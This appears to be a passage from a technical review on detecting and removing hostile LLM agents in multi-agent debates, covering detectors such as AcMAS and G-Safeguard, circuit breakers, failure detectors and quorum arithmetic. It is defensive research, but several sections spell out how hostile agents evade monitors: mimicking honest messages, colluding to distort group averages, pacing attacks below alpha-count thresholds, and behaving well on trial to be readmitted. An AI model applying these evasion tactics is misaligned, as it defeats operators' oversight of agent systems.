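Messages are only the end product of an agent's computation. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, look instead at activations, the internal numbers that a model calculates as it writes. Their detector, AcMAS, takes the activations of the model's last layer at the final token of a message. It compares them with a prototype, the average of the activations from runs known to be normal. If h is the agent's list of activations, scaled to length one, and μ is the prototype, the divergence is

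δ = 1 − h · μ,

where h · μ is larger the more closely the two point in the same direction. AcMAS flags the agent if δ is above 0.12. About 50 normal runs are enough to build a good prototype, but each type of model needs its own.

Xu and colleagues tested AcMAS on five kinds of attack, including injected prompts that closely resembled ordinary ones. In groups that worked in rounds, it had an AUROC of about 0.99 and wrongly flagged 4% to 6% of honest agents. G-Safeguard wrongly flagged 20% to 26% in the same tests, and BlindGuard 30% to 35%. When agents worked at their own pace, AcMAS performed almost as well, but G-Safeguard's AUROC fell to 0.61–0.71, and it wrongly flagged about half of the honest agents. G-Safeguard's graph relies on every agent speaking once per round, which happens in a standard debate but not in many other agent systems.

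AcMAS can also correct a flagged agent instead of removing it, by pushing its activations back towards the prototype and having it answer again. In a task divided among five specialists, G-Safeguard's removals reduced the completion rate from 96% to 68%, while AcMAS's correction kept it at 96%. A debate among equals depends less on any one member, so removing one should do less harm there.

The main obstacle is access to activations, which operators can read in open-weight models that they run themselves but not in a closed model behind a commercial interface. A hostile owner could also submit false activations, as with CP-WBFT's probe. Xu and colleagues leave open how well AcMAS would cope with an attacker who gradually shifts what counts as normal.

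Token-level confidence requires less access, since some commercial interfaces report the probabilities of the tokens they produce. Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, measure a model's uncertainty at each position by its entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the probability of each possible next token and the sum covers all of them. Entropy is zero if the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more options. Zhang and colleagues average the highest entropies in a message, since most tokens are easy to predict, and convert the average into a confidence score. Their system then either withholds messages with low confidence or shows the score to the recipients and tells them to give uncertain messages less weight.

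This score does not come from the agent's own report, unlike the stated confidence in CP-WBFT. It will still penalise an honest agent that is unsure of a correct answer, and let through one that is confidently wrong.

The table compares the signals. The false-positive rates come from the tests of AcMAS in groups that worked in rounds. The AUROC figures come from several sets of tests and are not directly comparable.

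| Detector | Signal | Training data | AUROC | Honest agents wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Embeddings of messages, and who sent them to whom | Debates with labelled attackers | 0.91–1.00; 0.60–0.64 on an unfamiliar attack | 20–26% |
| BlindGuard | Embeddings compared with neighbours and the whole group | Attack-free debates | 0.56–0.94 | 30–35% |
| XG-Guard | Embeddings of messages and of single tokens | Attack-free debates | 0.87–0.996 | Not reported |
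| AcMAS | Internal activations | Attack-free runs | 0.99 | 4–6% |
| Token confidence | Probabilities of the tokens | None | 0.83–0.91 in round one (probably AUROC) | Not reported |

Except for G-Safeguard's failure on an unfamiliar attack, these results come from comparisons run by the developers of the newest detector in each, and they tend to favour that detector. The order of the rows is therefore less reliable than the figures suggest.

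If attacks are rare, most flags would be wrong even at the lowest false-positive rate here. On maths questions, AcMAS caught 95% of compromised agents and wrongly flagged 5% of honest ones. Suppose an operator runs 100 debates with seven agents each, and only two agents, both in the same debate, are hostile. Checking every agent once would produce about two correct flags and 35 false ones, so about 95% of the flags would be wrong. G-Safeguard's false-positive rate in the same test was 23%, which would produce about 160 false flags. For an operator who expects few attacks, a single flag is therefore weak evidence, even from a detector with a high AUROC.

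### Honest agents can differ more than attackers do

Detectors based on embeddings work only if hostile messages lie further from the honest ones than the honest ones lie from each other. Xu, Ounis and colleagues found that this condition often fails when agents explain their answers freely. In their experiments, ten agents judged whether evidence supported climate claims. The hostile agents gave the same verdict as most of the honest ones and cited real evidence, but corrupted the reasoning that connected the evidence to the verdict.

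In a pilot with ten claims, Xu, Ounis and colleagues measured the angle between each message's embedding and the centre of the honest ones. Half of the honest messages were within about 30 degrees of the centre, but a tenth were more than 57 degrees away. Attacks were typically 33 to 49 degrees away, depending on the type of attack. A threshold that kept nine out of ten honest messages would therefore let through more than half of the attacks of every type.

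A much simpler check did better. For each agent, it collects the words that more than half of the other agents used, and compares them with the agent's own words. The measure of overlap is the number of words on both lists divided by the number of different words on the two lists together. If an agent uses 40 different words, the common list has 30 and 20 are on both, the overlap is 20/50, or 0.4. A low overlap makes the agent suspicious. Xu, Ounis and colleagues compared several checks, setting each threshold so that it wrongly rejected 5% of honest messages:

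| Check | AUROC | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Specially trained encoder, which produces the embeddings | 0.62–0.74 | 0–8% |
| Word overlap | 0.87–0.98 | 38–80% |
| GPT-4o judging whether the evidence supports the reasoning | 0.78–0.88 | 10–50% |
| Overlap in the evidence cited | 0.55–0.61 | 0% |

The GPT-4o figures come from the ten-claim pilot and the others from 50 claims. The encoder does badly because it was trained to ignore differences in wording, and these attacks make small wording changes that alter what a sentence claims. The same encoder had scored 0.995 on an earlier test of how well it separated different verdicts. That ability has limited value in a debate, because the letters A to D already show who disagrees with whom, and the hard part is telling a hostile agent's disagreement from an honest one's.

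Xu, Ounis and colleagues say word overlap is trivially easy to game in principle, and they did not test an attacker who knew about it. It also measures only whether agents say the same thing, so it would treat an error that most of the group shares as normal.

Another option is to restrict what agents may write. The stricter output format described earlier reduced the scatter among honest agents' messages enough for the attacks to stand out. However, this evidence comes from only eight claims, and such a format leaves little room for discussion.

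### Similar reasons do not make a verdict safer

Xu, Ounis and colleagues proved that comparing agents' reasons does not let a group accept any verdict that a vote count alone could not guarantee. Their protocol looks for a cluster of agents that give the same verdict for similar reasons. If the cluster contains more than (n + f)/2 agents, its verdict is certain to be the one that most honest agents hold. Their containment lemma states that any verdict with such a cluster also leads every other verdict by more than f votes.

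In a group of seven with two hostile members, the cluster needs at least five agents, which leaves at most two votes for any other answer. The cluster's answer therefore leads by at least three votes. An operator who required a lead of more than two votes would accept the same verdict without reading the reasons. On 50 claims, adding the comparison of reasons to this rule did not change which verdicts the protocol accepted. The comparison can still add a record of the reasons behind a verdict, which may matter to someone who audits the decision later.

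With a smaller cluster, similar reasons can even count in favour of the wrong verdict. In one test, five honest agents found the evidence insufficient and three thought it supported the claim. Two hostile agents joined the three, creating a tie that the protocol's fixed rule broke in favour of "support". The protocol then certified that verdict because the five agents behind it gave similar enough reasons. Xu, Ounis and colleagues fixed this by requiring a lead of at least one vote.

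### Hostile messages that resemble honest ones

The attackers in most tests of G-Safeguard and similar detectors wrote conspicuously. Zhang and colleagues argue that good results in these tests may show only that the detector recognises that style. They also prove that a detector may have to accept hostile messages that resemble honest ones. Suppose it gives every honest message a score of at least γ and accepts any message that scores zero or more. If the score can change by at most L for each unit of distance between embeddings, the detector must accept everything within γ/L of an honest message. With γ = 2 and L = 4, for example, it accepts any hostile message within a distance of 0.5 of an honest one.

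Training on conspicuous attackers makes this worse, because the detector can separate the two groups without drawing its boundary close to the honest messages. The proof does not cover how harmful a message inside the boundary can be, so Zhang and colleagues tested this with hostile messages closer to honest ones. The table gives the accuracy of groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents on general-knowledge questions. GUARDIAN, another detector based on embeddings, tracks how the graph changes from round to round.

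| Defence | No attack | Conspicuous attack | Less conspicuous attacks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 21.4% | 38.8% |
| G-Safeguard | 68.0% | 42.4% | 39.3% |
| GUARDIAN | 67.0% | 34.2% | 32.6% |
| Token confidence | 68.0% | 62.4% | 52.7% |

The less conspicuous attacks did less damage when there was no defence. But G-Safeguard, which had doubled accuracy under the conspicuous attack, gave almost no protection against them, and GUARDIAN made the results worse. On a set of reasoning problems, G-Safeguard also lowered accuracy, from 38.3% to 23.3%, presumably because it silenced honest agents.

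The result varied across settings. With Qwen3-4B agents on maths questions, G-Safeguard raised accuracy under the less conspicuous attacks from 80.6% to 89.3%, almost as much as token confidence did. Miao and colleagues also tested their detector, BlindGuard, against an attack adapted to it, and its AUROC stayed between 0.76 and 0.84. But they describe the attack as simple, and Zhang and colleagues did not test BlindGuard.

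An honest dissenter such as agent 5 is hard to distinguish from an attacker by how far its messages are from those of other agents. In one of the tests by Zhang and colleagues, hostile messages were on average 0.156 away from honest ones, while honest messages that backed different answers were 0.162 away from each other.

### The evidence fades as the debate goes on

As agents read and repeat each other's arguments, their messages become more alike, and so do the signals that detectors rely on. Zhang and colleagues measured how well two signals separated hostile agents from honest ones after each round, without intervention. They do not name the metric, but it appears to be AUROC.

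| Signal and attack | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, conspicuous attack | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Confidence, conspicuous attack | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Embeddings, less conspicuous attacks | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Confidence, less conspicuous attacks | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

A conspicuous attacker is easy to spot in every round. Against the less conspicuous attacks, embeddings gave little information at first and none by round three. Confidence was useful in round one but had lost most of its value by round three. Acting early keeps later evidence useful. When the system withheld low-confidence messages from the start, the confidence signal fell only to 0.75 by round three, because fewer honest agents had picked up the attacker's claims.

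The speed of the decline depends on who hears whom. Zhang and colleagues recorded the first round in which the AUROC fell below a set threshold, and how often the group ended up with the attacker's answer:

| Network | First round below the threshold | Attacker's answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 10% of possible links | 3 | 16% |
| Chain | 3 | 18% |
| Star | 2 | 22% |
| Random, 50% of possible links | 2 | 28% |
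| Random, 90% of possible links | 1 | 41% |
| Fully connected | 1 | 48% |

In a fully connected group, the signal was already below the threshold in round one. This is a problem for the standard debate, in which every agent reads every other agent's answer. It also complicates the choice of network. Chains suffered the most from a faulty agent in the tests by Huang and colleagues, where a single error could spoil the final product, but a chain slows the spread of a false argument when all the agents answer the same question and vote. Zhang and colleagues compared the networks using only one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and stronger agents may be harder to persuade.

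In the seven-agent debate, the best time to act is after the first answers and before anyone reads them, but the operator then has only one message from each agent, and agent 5's honest D may look as suspicious as the two votes for C. Another round provides more text, but by then agent 5 is repeating the arguments of agents 6 and 7, and agent 4 does the same a round later. The operator can go back to the first-round messages at any time, but each new round makes it harder to tell the agents that started the argument for C from those that came to believe it.

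## When to cut an agent off and when to readmit it

A detector scores each agent in each round, but the operator still needs a rule for when to act on the scores. Cutting an agent off at its first flag stops hostile arguments early but also removes many honest agents. Waiting for more flags protects honest agents but gives hostile arguments time to spread. Engineers working on web services, cars and spacecraft face a similar choice with components that fail intermittently, and some of their rules also apply to debates.

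### The circuit breaker

AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* with popularising the software version of the electrical switch. (Machine-learning researchers use the same name for an unrelated method of training a model to interrupt its own harmful outputs.) The breaker is a small program that sits between a service and its callers. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* gives it three states, named as in an electrical circuit, where current flows when the switch is closed:

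1. **Closed.** Calls go through, and the breaker counts recent failures. The count resets at regular intervals, so occasional failures do not add up. If it passes a threshold within one interval, the breaker opens.
2. **Open.** Every call fails at once without reaching the service. When a timer runs out, the breaker becomes half-open.
3. **Half-open.** A few trial calls go through. If a set number succeed in a row, the breaker closes. A single failure reopens it and restarts the timer.

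Operators can lengthen the timer if the fault persists, for example from a few seconds to a few minutes, and both guides recommend a manual override. The circuit breaker's main purpose is to stop failures from spreading, because callers that keep waiting for a dead service tie up memory and connections that other parts of the system need.

In a debate, the program would deliver agent 6's messages as usual while the breaker is closed and deliver none of them while it is open. In the half-open state, agent 6 would answer on trial, and the program would check the answer before anyone else read it. Each agent needs its own breaker. Microsoft warns that a breaker shared by several independent providers may block the healthy ones along with the faulty one.

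A circuit breaker is easy to copy, but failures are harder to detect in a debate. A failed web call produces an error code or a timeout, whereas a "failure" in a debate is usually a detector's estimate. Three rounds also leave little time to wait and then test an agent. An agent cut off after round one and tested in round two could return for round three at the earliest, so readmission is mostly relevant to groups that answer many questions together.

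### A cap on removals

Envoy, a program that distributes requests among copies of a service (hosts), removes hosts that keep failing. By default, it ejects a host after five server errors in a row, according to the settings file reproduced in Rust Digger's *outlier detection.proto*. The ejection lasts 30 seconds multiplied by the number of times the host has been ejected, up to a maximum. Envoy's *Outlier detection* explains that the program makes the first ejection immediately but checks how many hosts are already out before making another. By default, it ejects no more than 10% of the hosts, although it can always eject at least one.

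One reason for such a cap is that the remaining hosts have to take over the ejected host's work, which may overload them and make them look faulty too. The other is that when many hosts seem bad at once, the cause is probably either a faulty health check or a shared problem that ejection cannot fix, such as a broken database.

That second reason applies directly to debates. If a detector that looks for deviation from the group flags agents 1, 2 and 3 in round three, a program without a cap would remove everyone who still has the right answer. But Envoy's default would allow only one removal in a group of seven, leaving one of the two hostile agents in place. A cap of two matches the assumed number of attackers, but then a false flag on agent 5 in round one uses up a removal that the program may need for agent 6 or 7. The cap must also account for how each removal changes the vote.

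Colluding agents can also hide each other from a detector that compares members with the group average. Envoy's *Outlier detection (proto)* lists a setting of this kind, which measures how many standard deviations a host's success rate falls below the average. Suppose a debate program removes any agent whose quality score is more than two standard deviations below the average. If six agents have the same score and a seventh has a lower one, the seventh is 2.45 standard deviations below the average and is removed. If two of the seven share the same low score, they lower the average and widen the spread, so each is only 1.58 standard deviations below and both stay, however low their score is.

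### Suspecting without removing

Chandra and Toueg (1996) set out the standard theory of mistaken suspicion in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*. They studied processes (running programs) that can crash, on a network with no limit on message delay, so a silent process may have crashed or just be slow. Each process has a failure detector that keeps a list of suspects and can add or remove processes at any time.

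"Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems" describes detectors by two properties, completeness and accuracy. Completeness means that every crashed process is eventually suspected permanently. Accuracy limits how often the detector suspects processes that are still running. A detector that suspects every process is complete but useless, so a useful one needs some of both properties. The paper combines two grades of completeness with four of accuracy to define eight classes of detector.

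The weakest class of detector has only two requirements. For each crashed process, at least one correct process must eventually suspect it permanently, and from some point on, there must be at least one correct process that no correct process suspects. Such a detector can make infinitely many mistakes, but if a majority of the processes are correct, it still allows deterministic agreement, which would otherwise be impossible with unlimited delays.

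Chandra and Toueg's approach can tolerate so many mistakes because a suspected process stays in the group. The other processes stop waiting for it, but it can still send messages, which they must process. As in PBFT, a wrong suspicion threatens liveness but not safety. Chandra and Toueg contrast this with Isis, an earlier system that forced wrongly suspected processes out of the group. Because each mistake removed a working member, Isis had to set its timeouts conservatively, at more than ten seconds in the version they describe.

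An operator can treat slow agents as Chandra and Toueg recommend, by starting the next round without them and accepting their answers if they arrive later. This doesn't work for hostile agents. A crashed process does no harm by staying on the membership list, but a hostile agent can still persuade the other agents as long as it can send them messages.

Hostile agents cause two more problems for the theory. First, the "repentant" detectors that Chandra and Toueg describe must take a suspect off the list once it replies to a message, because the reply proves that it had not crashed, but no reply can prove that an agent is honest. Second, in their method for improving completeness, each process adopts the others' suspicions, so agent 6 could get agent 1 suspected by accusing it. If agents can accuse each other, the program should wait for f + 1 accusers (three here), as PBFT does before it changes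 its leader.

### Matching the response to the suspicion

Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, replaced the list of suspects with a level of suspicion that rises the longer a process stays silent. Each process regularly sends a short message, called a heartbeat, to show that it is running. The detector records the recent gaps between heartbeats, fits a normal distribution (the bell curve) to them, and calculates

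φ = −log₁₀ P(t),

where t is the time since the last heartbeat and P(t) is the probability that an ordinary gap would last longer than t. At φ = 1, a late heartbeat would still arrive about one time in ten, at φ = 2 one time in a hundred, and at φ = 3 one time in a thousand. If an agent usually takes 30 seconds to answer, with a standard deviation of five, φ reaches 1 after about 36 seconds, 2 after 42 and 3 after 45.

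Different levels of suspicion can trigger different actions. In an example by Hayashibara and colleagues, a program that assigns jobs first stops sending new ones to a suspect, then gives its unfinished jobs to others, and removes it only when suspicion is high. Hazelcast's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* documents the detection method as an option in the company's data-storage software.

Hayashibara and colleagues tested their detector for a week on nearly six million heartbeats sent from Switzerland to Japan. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 2 made mistakes much rarer. Raising it from 8 to 12 did so again, because single lost messages stopped causing false alarms. A threshold of 8 should, by the formula, allow only one mistake in 100 million. Lost messages still caused mistakes there, presumably because a bell curve fitted mostly to ordinary gaps makes the much longer gap after a loss look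 almost impossible. The scale is useful for ranking suspicions, but its probabilities are accurate only to the extent that the assumed distribution is.

Heartbeats only reveal agents that stop sending messages, and agents 6 and 7 keep sending them. An operator could convert a detector's score to the same scale by taking P as the share of honest messages that score at least as high. A score that 5% of honest messages reach or exceed has a φ of 1.3. The program might check a message again at a φ of 1, withhold it at 2, and take away the agent's vote and tools at 3. To directly estimate the score that only one in a thousand honest messages reach (a φ of 3), the operator would need several thousand messages from agents known to be honest, preferably on similar questions.

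### Passing and recurring faults

Most errors in computer hardware come from transient faults, which pass without lasting damage. *Optimal Discrimination between Transient and Permanent Faults* (Pizza, Strigini and colleagues, 1998) cites estimates that these are between four and 1,000 times as common as permanent faults. A system that discards a component after one error will soon run out of spares. But if a system waits too long to discard a faulty component, a second may fail while the first is still causing errors.

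Alpha-count is a simple way to balance these risks. Andrea Bondavalli developed it with Chiaradonna, Di Giandomenico and Grandoni (1996), in *Discriminating fault rate and persistency to improve fault treatment*, and the group analysed it further in *Threshold-based mechanisms to discriminate transient from intermittent faults* (2000). Each component has a score α, which starts at zero and changes after every check L:

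- α(L) = α(L − 1) + 1 if the component failed the check
- α(L) = K × α(L − 1) if it passed

K is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly old failures come to count for less. When the score α passes a threshold, the system treats the fault as permanent or intermittent (it comes and goes, but its cause is inside the component). With K = 0.5, an agent flagged in rounds one and three but not in round two scores 1, 0.5 and 1.5 in the three rounds. A threshold of 1.4 would therefore cut off any agent flagged twice in three rounds, while a threshold of 1.75 would do so only if the two flags came in consecutive rounds.

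*Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) reports a proof that a component with a permanent or intermittent fault will eventually reach any finite threshold. This is plausible for faults that recur at random, since a long enough run of failures will eventually occur. But an attacker can time its attacks to stay below the threshold. With K = 0.5, an agent flagged every second round has scores of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on just after each flag. These scores approach 2 but never reach it, so a threshold of 2.5 would never catch this agent, even though it attacks half the time.

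Serafini, Bondavalli and Suri (2007), in *Online Diagnosis and Recovery*, use two counters instead. Each failure adds to a penalty counter, and each clean round adds one to a reward counter, which returns to zero at the next failure. If the penalty reaches P, the system isolates the component. If the reward reaches R first, the system clears the record. When each round brings a flag with the same probability q, their formula for the chance that a first flag leads to isolation becomes

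(1 − (1 − q)ᴿ)ᴾ⁻¹.

The expression in the outer brackets is the chance of another flag within the next R rounds, and this has to happen P − 1 times before an agent is isolated. With P = 3 and R = 5, an honest agent flagged in 5% of rounds has about a 5% chance of isolation after its first flag, while an attacker flagged in 80% of rounds has a 99.9% chance. However, Serafini and colleagues assume that healthy components fail less often than unhealthy ones. An attacker can avoid isolation by waiting for five clean rounds after every attack, which clears its record each time.

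### One flag or two in the seven-agent debate

Suppose that in each of the three rounds, a detector catches each hostile agent 80% of the time and wrongly flags each honest one 5% of the time. For now, treat all these checks as independent.

If the program cuts off any agent at its first flag, all five honest agents stay in the debate only if none of their 15 checks flags them. The chance of this is 0.95¹⁵, or 46%, so the program removes at least one honest agent in 54% of debates. It catches each hostile agent with probability 1 − 0.2³, or 99%.

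If the program requires two flags, an honest agent's risk of removal is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. The chance of losing at least one of the five honest agents falls to about 4%. The chance of catching each hostile agent falls only to 90%, which looks like an excellent trade before accounting for timing.

The program can check each message before passing it on. The vote follows round three, so other agents read only the messages from rounds one and two. Agents 6 and 7 therefore have four messages between them that could persuade others. On average, 0.5 of these get through under the one-flag rule and 2.7 under the two-flag rule, which always lets through both first-round messages. In the example debate, agent 5 switched to C after reading those two messages.

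Two variants of the two-flag rule work better than the rule itself. In one, the program withholds each flagged message but removes the agent only after a second flag. In the other, it runs two different detectors and removes an agent when both flag it in the same round. The table assumes that both detectors have the same error rates and make mistakes independently of each other.

| Rule | At least one honest agent removed | Each hostile agent removed after round 1 / 2 / 3 | Hostile messages read, out of 4 |
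|---|---|---|---|
| Remove at the first flag | 54% | 80% / 96% / 99% | 0.5 |
| Remove at the second flag | 4% | 0% / 64% / 90% | 2.7 |
| Withhold flagged messages, remove at the second flag | 4% | 0% / 64% / 90% | 0.8 |
| Remove when two detectors agree in one round | 4% | 64% / 87% / 95% | 1.0 |

Withholding a suspected agent's messages is attractive because mistakes do little harm. On average, the group loses one honest message every two debates, and the agent keeps its vote and can speak again in the next round.

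Real rounds are correlated because an agent keeps its instructions and style, so a detector that flags or misses it in round one will probably do the same in round two. In the extreme case, the detector always flags the same 5% of honest agents and always misses the same 20% of attackers. Both rules then remove at least one honest agent in 23% of debates and catch each hostile agent 80% of the time, so waiting for a second flag only delays removal. Persuasion also links the rounds, because honest agents start repeating hostile arguments and become harder to tell from attackers. Ordinary debates would probably fall between the independent case and the extreme case.

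This is a reason to get the second opinion from a different kind of evidence rather than from a later round. If the first detector reads embeddings, a second check that reads activations or replays the agent's output is more likely to make different mistakes. Two detectors that both measure how far a message strays from the group will tend to flag the same honest dissenter.

The right number of flags also depends on how common attackers are. Pizza and colleagues recommend calculating the probability of a fault first and deciding what to do about it separately, because the decision also depends on factors such as how many spares are left. With these error rates, each flag multiplies the odds that an agent is hostile by 0.8/0.05, or 16. If two of seven agents are hostile, a single flag raises the probability from 29% to 86%. If two in 700 are hostile, two independent flags raise it to only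 42%, and three raise it to 92%. An operator who rarely sees attacks should therefore hesitate to expel an agent even after two flags, though withholding its message may still be worthwhile because it does little harm.

### Letting an agent back in

Serafini and colleagues treat isolation as a period of observation. An isolated component keeps sending its messages on schedule, and the other components check them but don't use them for the services in question. After enough rounds without a failure, the component returns with a penalty, so fewer failures will isolate it again. A second counter can exclude it permanently after a set number of failed recoveries. Agent 6 could similarly keep answering questions while the program withholds its answers from the other agents and the vote.

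Such a trial works on a broken service because the service behaves the same in a test as in normal use, so if the database is still down, the test call fails. A hostile agent, however, can answer honestly until it is readmitted. It may even be able to tell that it is on trial, since no other agent responds to its arguments.

After one flag in the seven-agent debate, the probability that agent 6 is hostile is 86%. If a hostile agent attacks during the trial as often as before, it passes each check 20% of the time, compared with 95% for an honest agent, so four clean checks would reduce the probability that agent 6 is hostile to about 1%. But if a hostile agent behaves well during the trial, it passes as often as an honest one, and the probability stays at 86% after any number of clean checks. Pizza and colleagues found a milder version of this limit in hardware, where even an endless run of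 passed tests usually leaves some probability of a permanent fault, partly because the tests may be unable to trigger it.

AWS suggests that a web service which has recovered could close the circuit itself to save time. Applying this to agents would be dangerous because a suspected agent could end its own quarantine.

Evidence of a repair is a better basis for readmission than good behaviour. Microsoft notes that recovery depends on outside action, such as restarting a component or repairing a connection, so a circuit breaker's trial call only checks whether that action worked. If a web page corrupted the agent, the operator can delete the page and restart the agent from an earlier state. If the hostile instructions come from the agent's owner, the operator has nothing to repair, so a trial would be pointless.

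Often the operator won't know which of these cases applies. Making each exclusion longer than the last limits the damage without requiring the operator to decide. Suppose an attacker passes every trial, attacks on the first question after each return, and is caught every time. If its exclusions last one question, then two, then three, and so on, its tenth attack comes on question 55. If they start at one question and double each time, its tenth attack comes on question 521. Once exclusions reach a maximum length, such as the one Envoy sets, the attacks would continue at a steady rate.

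These rules can also remove honest agents. If any flag leads to exclusion and the third exclusion is permanent, an honest agent with a 5% chance of being flagged at each check will receive its third after 60 checks on average. Old exclusions therefore have to expire, but this also clears the record of an attacker that waits long enough. An attacker can also behave well on a hundred questions that do not matter to it and attack only on one that does.

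## What each removal does to the vote

Removing an agent silences it and also shrinks the group. If the operator of the seven-agent debate removes agent 6, six agents remain, and the number of hostile agents falls to one only if agent 6 was hostile. The condition for Byzantine agreement, n ≥ 3f + 1, depends on both numbers, so a removal can restore the condition or break it.

### Gains and losses from one removal

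A group's slack, n − 3f − 1, is the margin by which it meets the condition, where f is the actual number of Byzantine members. Removing a Byzantine member lowers both n and f by one, so slack becomes (n − 1) − 3(f − 1) − 1, which is two higher than before. Removing an honest member lowers only n, so slack falls by one. If a flag is right with probability p, the expected change is

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1,

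which is positive if p is above one-third. An operator can therefore be wrong more often than right and still raise the expected slack.

For a simple majority, the margin is the number of honest members minus the number of Byzantine ones, n − 2f. Removing a Byzantine member raises the margin by one and removing an honest member lowers it by one, so flags have to be right more than half the time to raise it on average. In general, if the condition is n ≥ kf + 1, the break-even accuracy is 1/k. Strong consensus on four options requires n ≥ 4f + 1, so flags need to be right more than a quarter of the time. Stricter conditions have lower break-even points because each Byzantine member adds more to the number of members required.

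With the detector from the previous section, a single flag is 86% likely to be right if two of seven agents are hostile, and removing the flagged agent raises expected slack by 1.6. If only two in 700 are hostile, a single flag is about 4% likely to be right, and removing the agent lowers expected slack by 0.9. A second independent flag on the same agent raises the probability to 42%. Removal then increases expected slack in the Byzantine condition but still reduces the expected majority margin.

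The majority margin also depends on honest agents voting for the right answer. In round three of the example, C leads 4–3. Removing agent 5, which is honest but now backs C, produces the same 3–3 tie as removing agent 6. Removing agent 1 by mistake widens C's lead to 4–2.

### A higher average can mean a weaker guarantee

The condition either holds or fails, so average slack can be misleading. Seven agents with two hostile members have a slack of zero, which is just enough to meet the condition. Removing a hostile agent leaves one hostile agent among six and raises slack to two. Removing an honest one leaves two hostile agents among six and lowers slack to −1, so the condition fails. A removal that is right with probability p therefore turns a certain guarantee into one that holds with probability p. At 86% accuracy, expected slack rises, but the guarantee has a 14% chance of failing.

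| Hostile agents among seven | Slack at the start | After one right removal | After one wrong removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 | −4 |

If three of the seven agents are hostile, the group already has no guarantee. Removing one hostile agent does not restore it, but removing two does, because the remaining five agents include only one hostile member and the condition holds again. If each of the two flags is independently right 80% of the time, the chance that both are right is 64%.

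With two hostile agents, removing two suspects at once is safer than removing one. If only one of the two flags is right, one hostile agent remains among five and slack is one, so the condition still holds. It fails only if both flags are wrong. If each flag is independently right 80% of the time, the condition holds with 96% probability after removing two suspects, compared with 80% after removing one.

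*Efficient Secure Multi-party Computation* (Hirt, Maurer and Przydatek, 2000) uses similar arithmetic for a different problem, in which several players compute a result from their private inputs without revealing them. When the players detect cheating, they usually can't agree on who did it, but they can find a pair that contains at least one cheater. They remove both and continue with n − 2 players and a limit of t − 1 cheaters, where t was the old limit. Slack measured against that limit rises by one, even if one of the two was honest. Each disruption leads to the removal of at least one cheater, so there can be at most t disruptions. The players can therefore check for cheating less often, and the communication needed for each multiplication grows with n³ instead of n⁶. Honest players who are removed can still provide inputs and receive results.

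Two agents in a debate form such a pair if they give contradictory accounts of an unsigned message that one sent to the other, because at least one of them must be wrong. A disagreement over the answer doesn't qualify, because both agents may be honest. Removing two honest agents lowers slack by two, while removing one honest and one hostile agent raises it by one. If no pair contains two hostile agents, removing pairs raises expected slack only if more than two-thirds of them contain a hostile agent.

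Hirt and colleagues exclude from their model attackers who can give up control of one player and take over another. A persuasive agent is worse, because it can win over others without giving up control of any. Each honest agent that starts spreading the attacker's answer raises f by one and leaves n unchanged, so slack falls by three, as much as it would after three wrong removals. This is the main argument for removing agents 6 and 7 even though seven agents can tolerate two hostile ones.

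### Why a flag does not lower the limit

In practice, a designer doesn't know f and chooses the quorum using an assumed upper limit, t. Lowering t from two to one after removing agent 6 is risky because the flag may have been wrong. With t = 1, six members meet the condition and a quorum of four appears to be enough. But if the flag was wrong, two hostile agents remain among the six, and the group could accept both B and C, as in the earlier six-member example.

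The safe course is to keep t = 2. Any two quorums then share an honest member if the quorum is larger than (n + t)/2:

| Members left | Smallest safe quorum for t = 2 | Members that can abstain without blocking it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |

With six members and a quorum of five, the group cannot make two conflicting decisions, so the removal does not threaten safety, whether or not the flag was right. If the flag was right, the five honest agents can still form a quorum. If it was wrong, liveness is at risk because only four honest agents remain and the hostile ones can block a decision. After two removals, the honest agents can form a quorum as long as at least one removal was right.

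Proof of a fault, such as two contradictory signed answers, can justify lowering t only if t is a limit on how many agents the attacker can ever control. If that limit is two, catching one agent leaves at most one. If agents go wrong independently, catching one is no evidence about the rest. If all seven read the same web page, one corrupted agent is a reason to suspect the others. *Dynamic Byzantine Quorum Systems* (Alvisi, Malkhi and colleagues, 2000) describes an earlier protocol that treats a detected fault as a sign that fewer faults remain. The paper's own approach may instead treat the fault as a sign that the original limit was too optimistic, and raise the limit.

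*Threat Adaptive Byzantine Fault Tolerant State-Machine Replication* (Simões Silva, Graczyk and colleagues, 2021) bases the limit on a threat detector, which estimates how capable and determined attackers currently are but doesn't try to identify compromised replicas. When the threat falls, the replicas agree to switch to a smaller, faster group. They also agree in advance on the stronger group they will return to, because reaching agreement might take too long once the threat has risen. A debate operator could similarly use more agents for questions that an attacker would have reason to influence.

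### How many accusers a removal should need

If the agents decide whom to remove, requiring f + 1 accusers ensures that at least one accuser is honest. *Secure Agreement Protocols* (Reiter, 1994) describes this approach in Rampart, the system whose removals Castro and Liskov criticised. In a group of seven, three honest members can force a removal by requesting it, but two corrupt members cannot do so by themselves. Rampart's members request a removal mainly when another member fails to respond in time. Language models would have to judge whether an argument is dishonest, and honest models will sometimes get this wrong.

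Suppose each honest agent accuses a given hostile agent 80% of the time and a given honest one 5% of the time, and that all these judgements are independent. The hostile agents, 6 and 7, accuse all five honest agents and never each other.

| Accusers required | At least one honest agent removed | A given hostile agent removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64% | 94% |
| 4 | 7% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 33% |

With a threshold of three, the two hostile agents can both accuse any honest agent, and one mistaken accusation from another honest agent is then enough to reach the threshold. To handle a similar problem, He and Yu add a separate allowance, e, for members that follow the rules but endorse the same wrong judgement. Applying that allowance to accusations would require f + e + 1 accusers, or four if f = 2 and e = 1.

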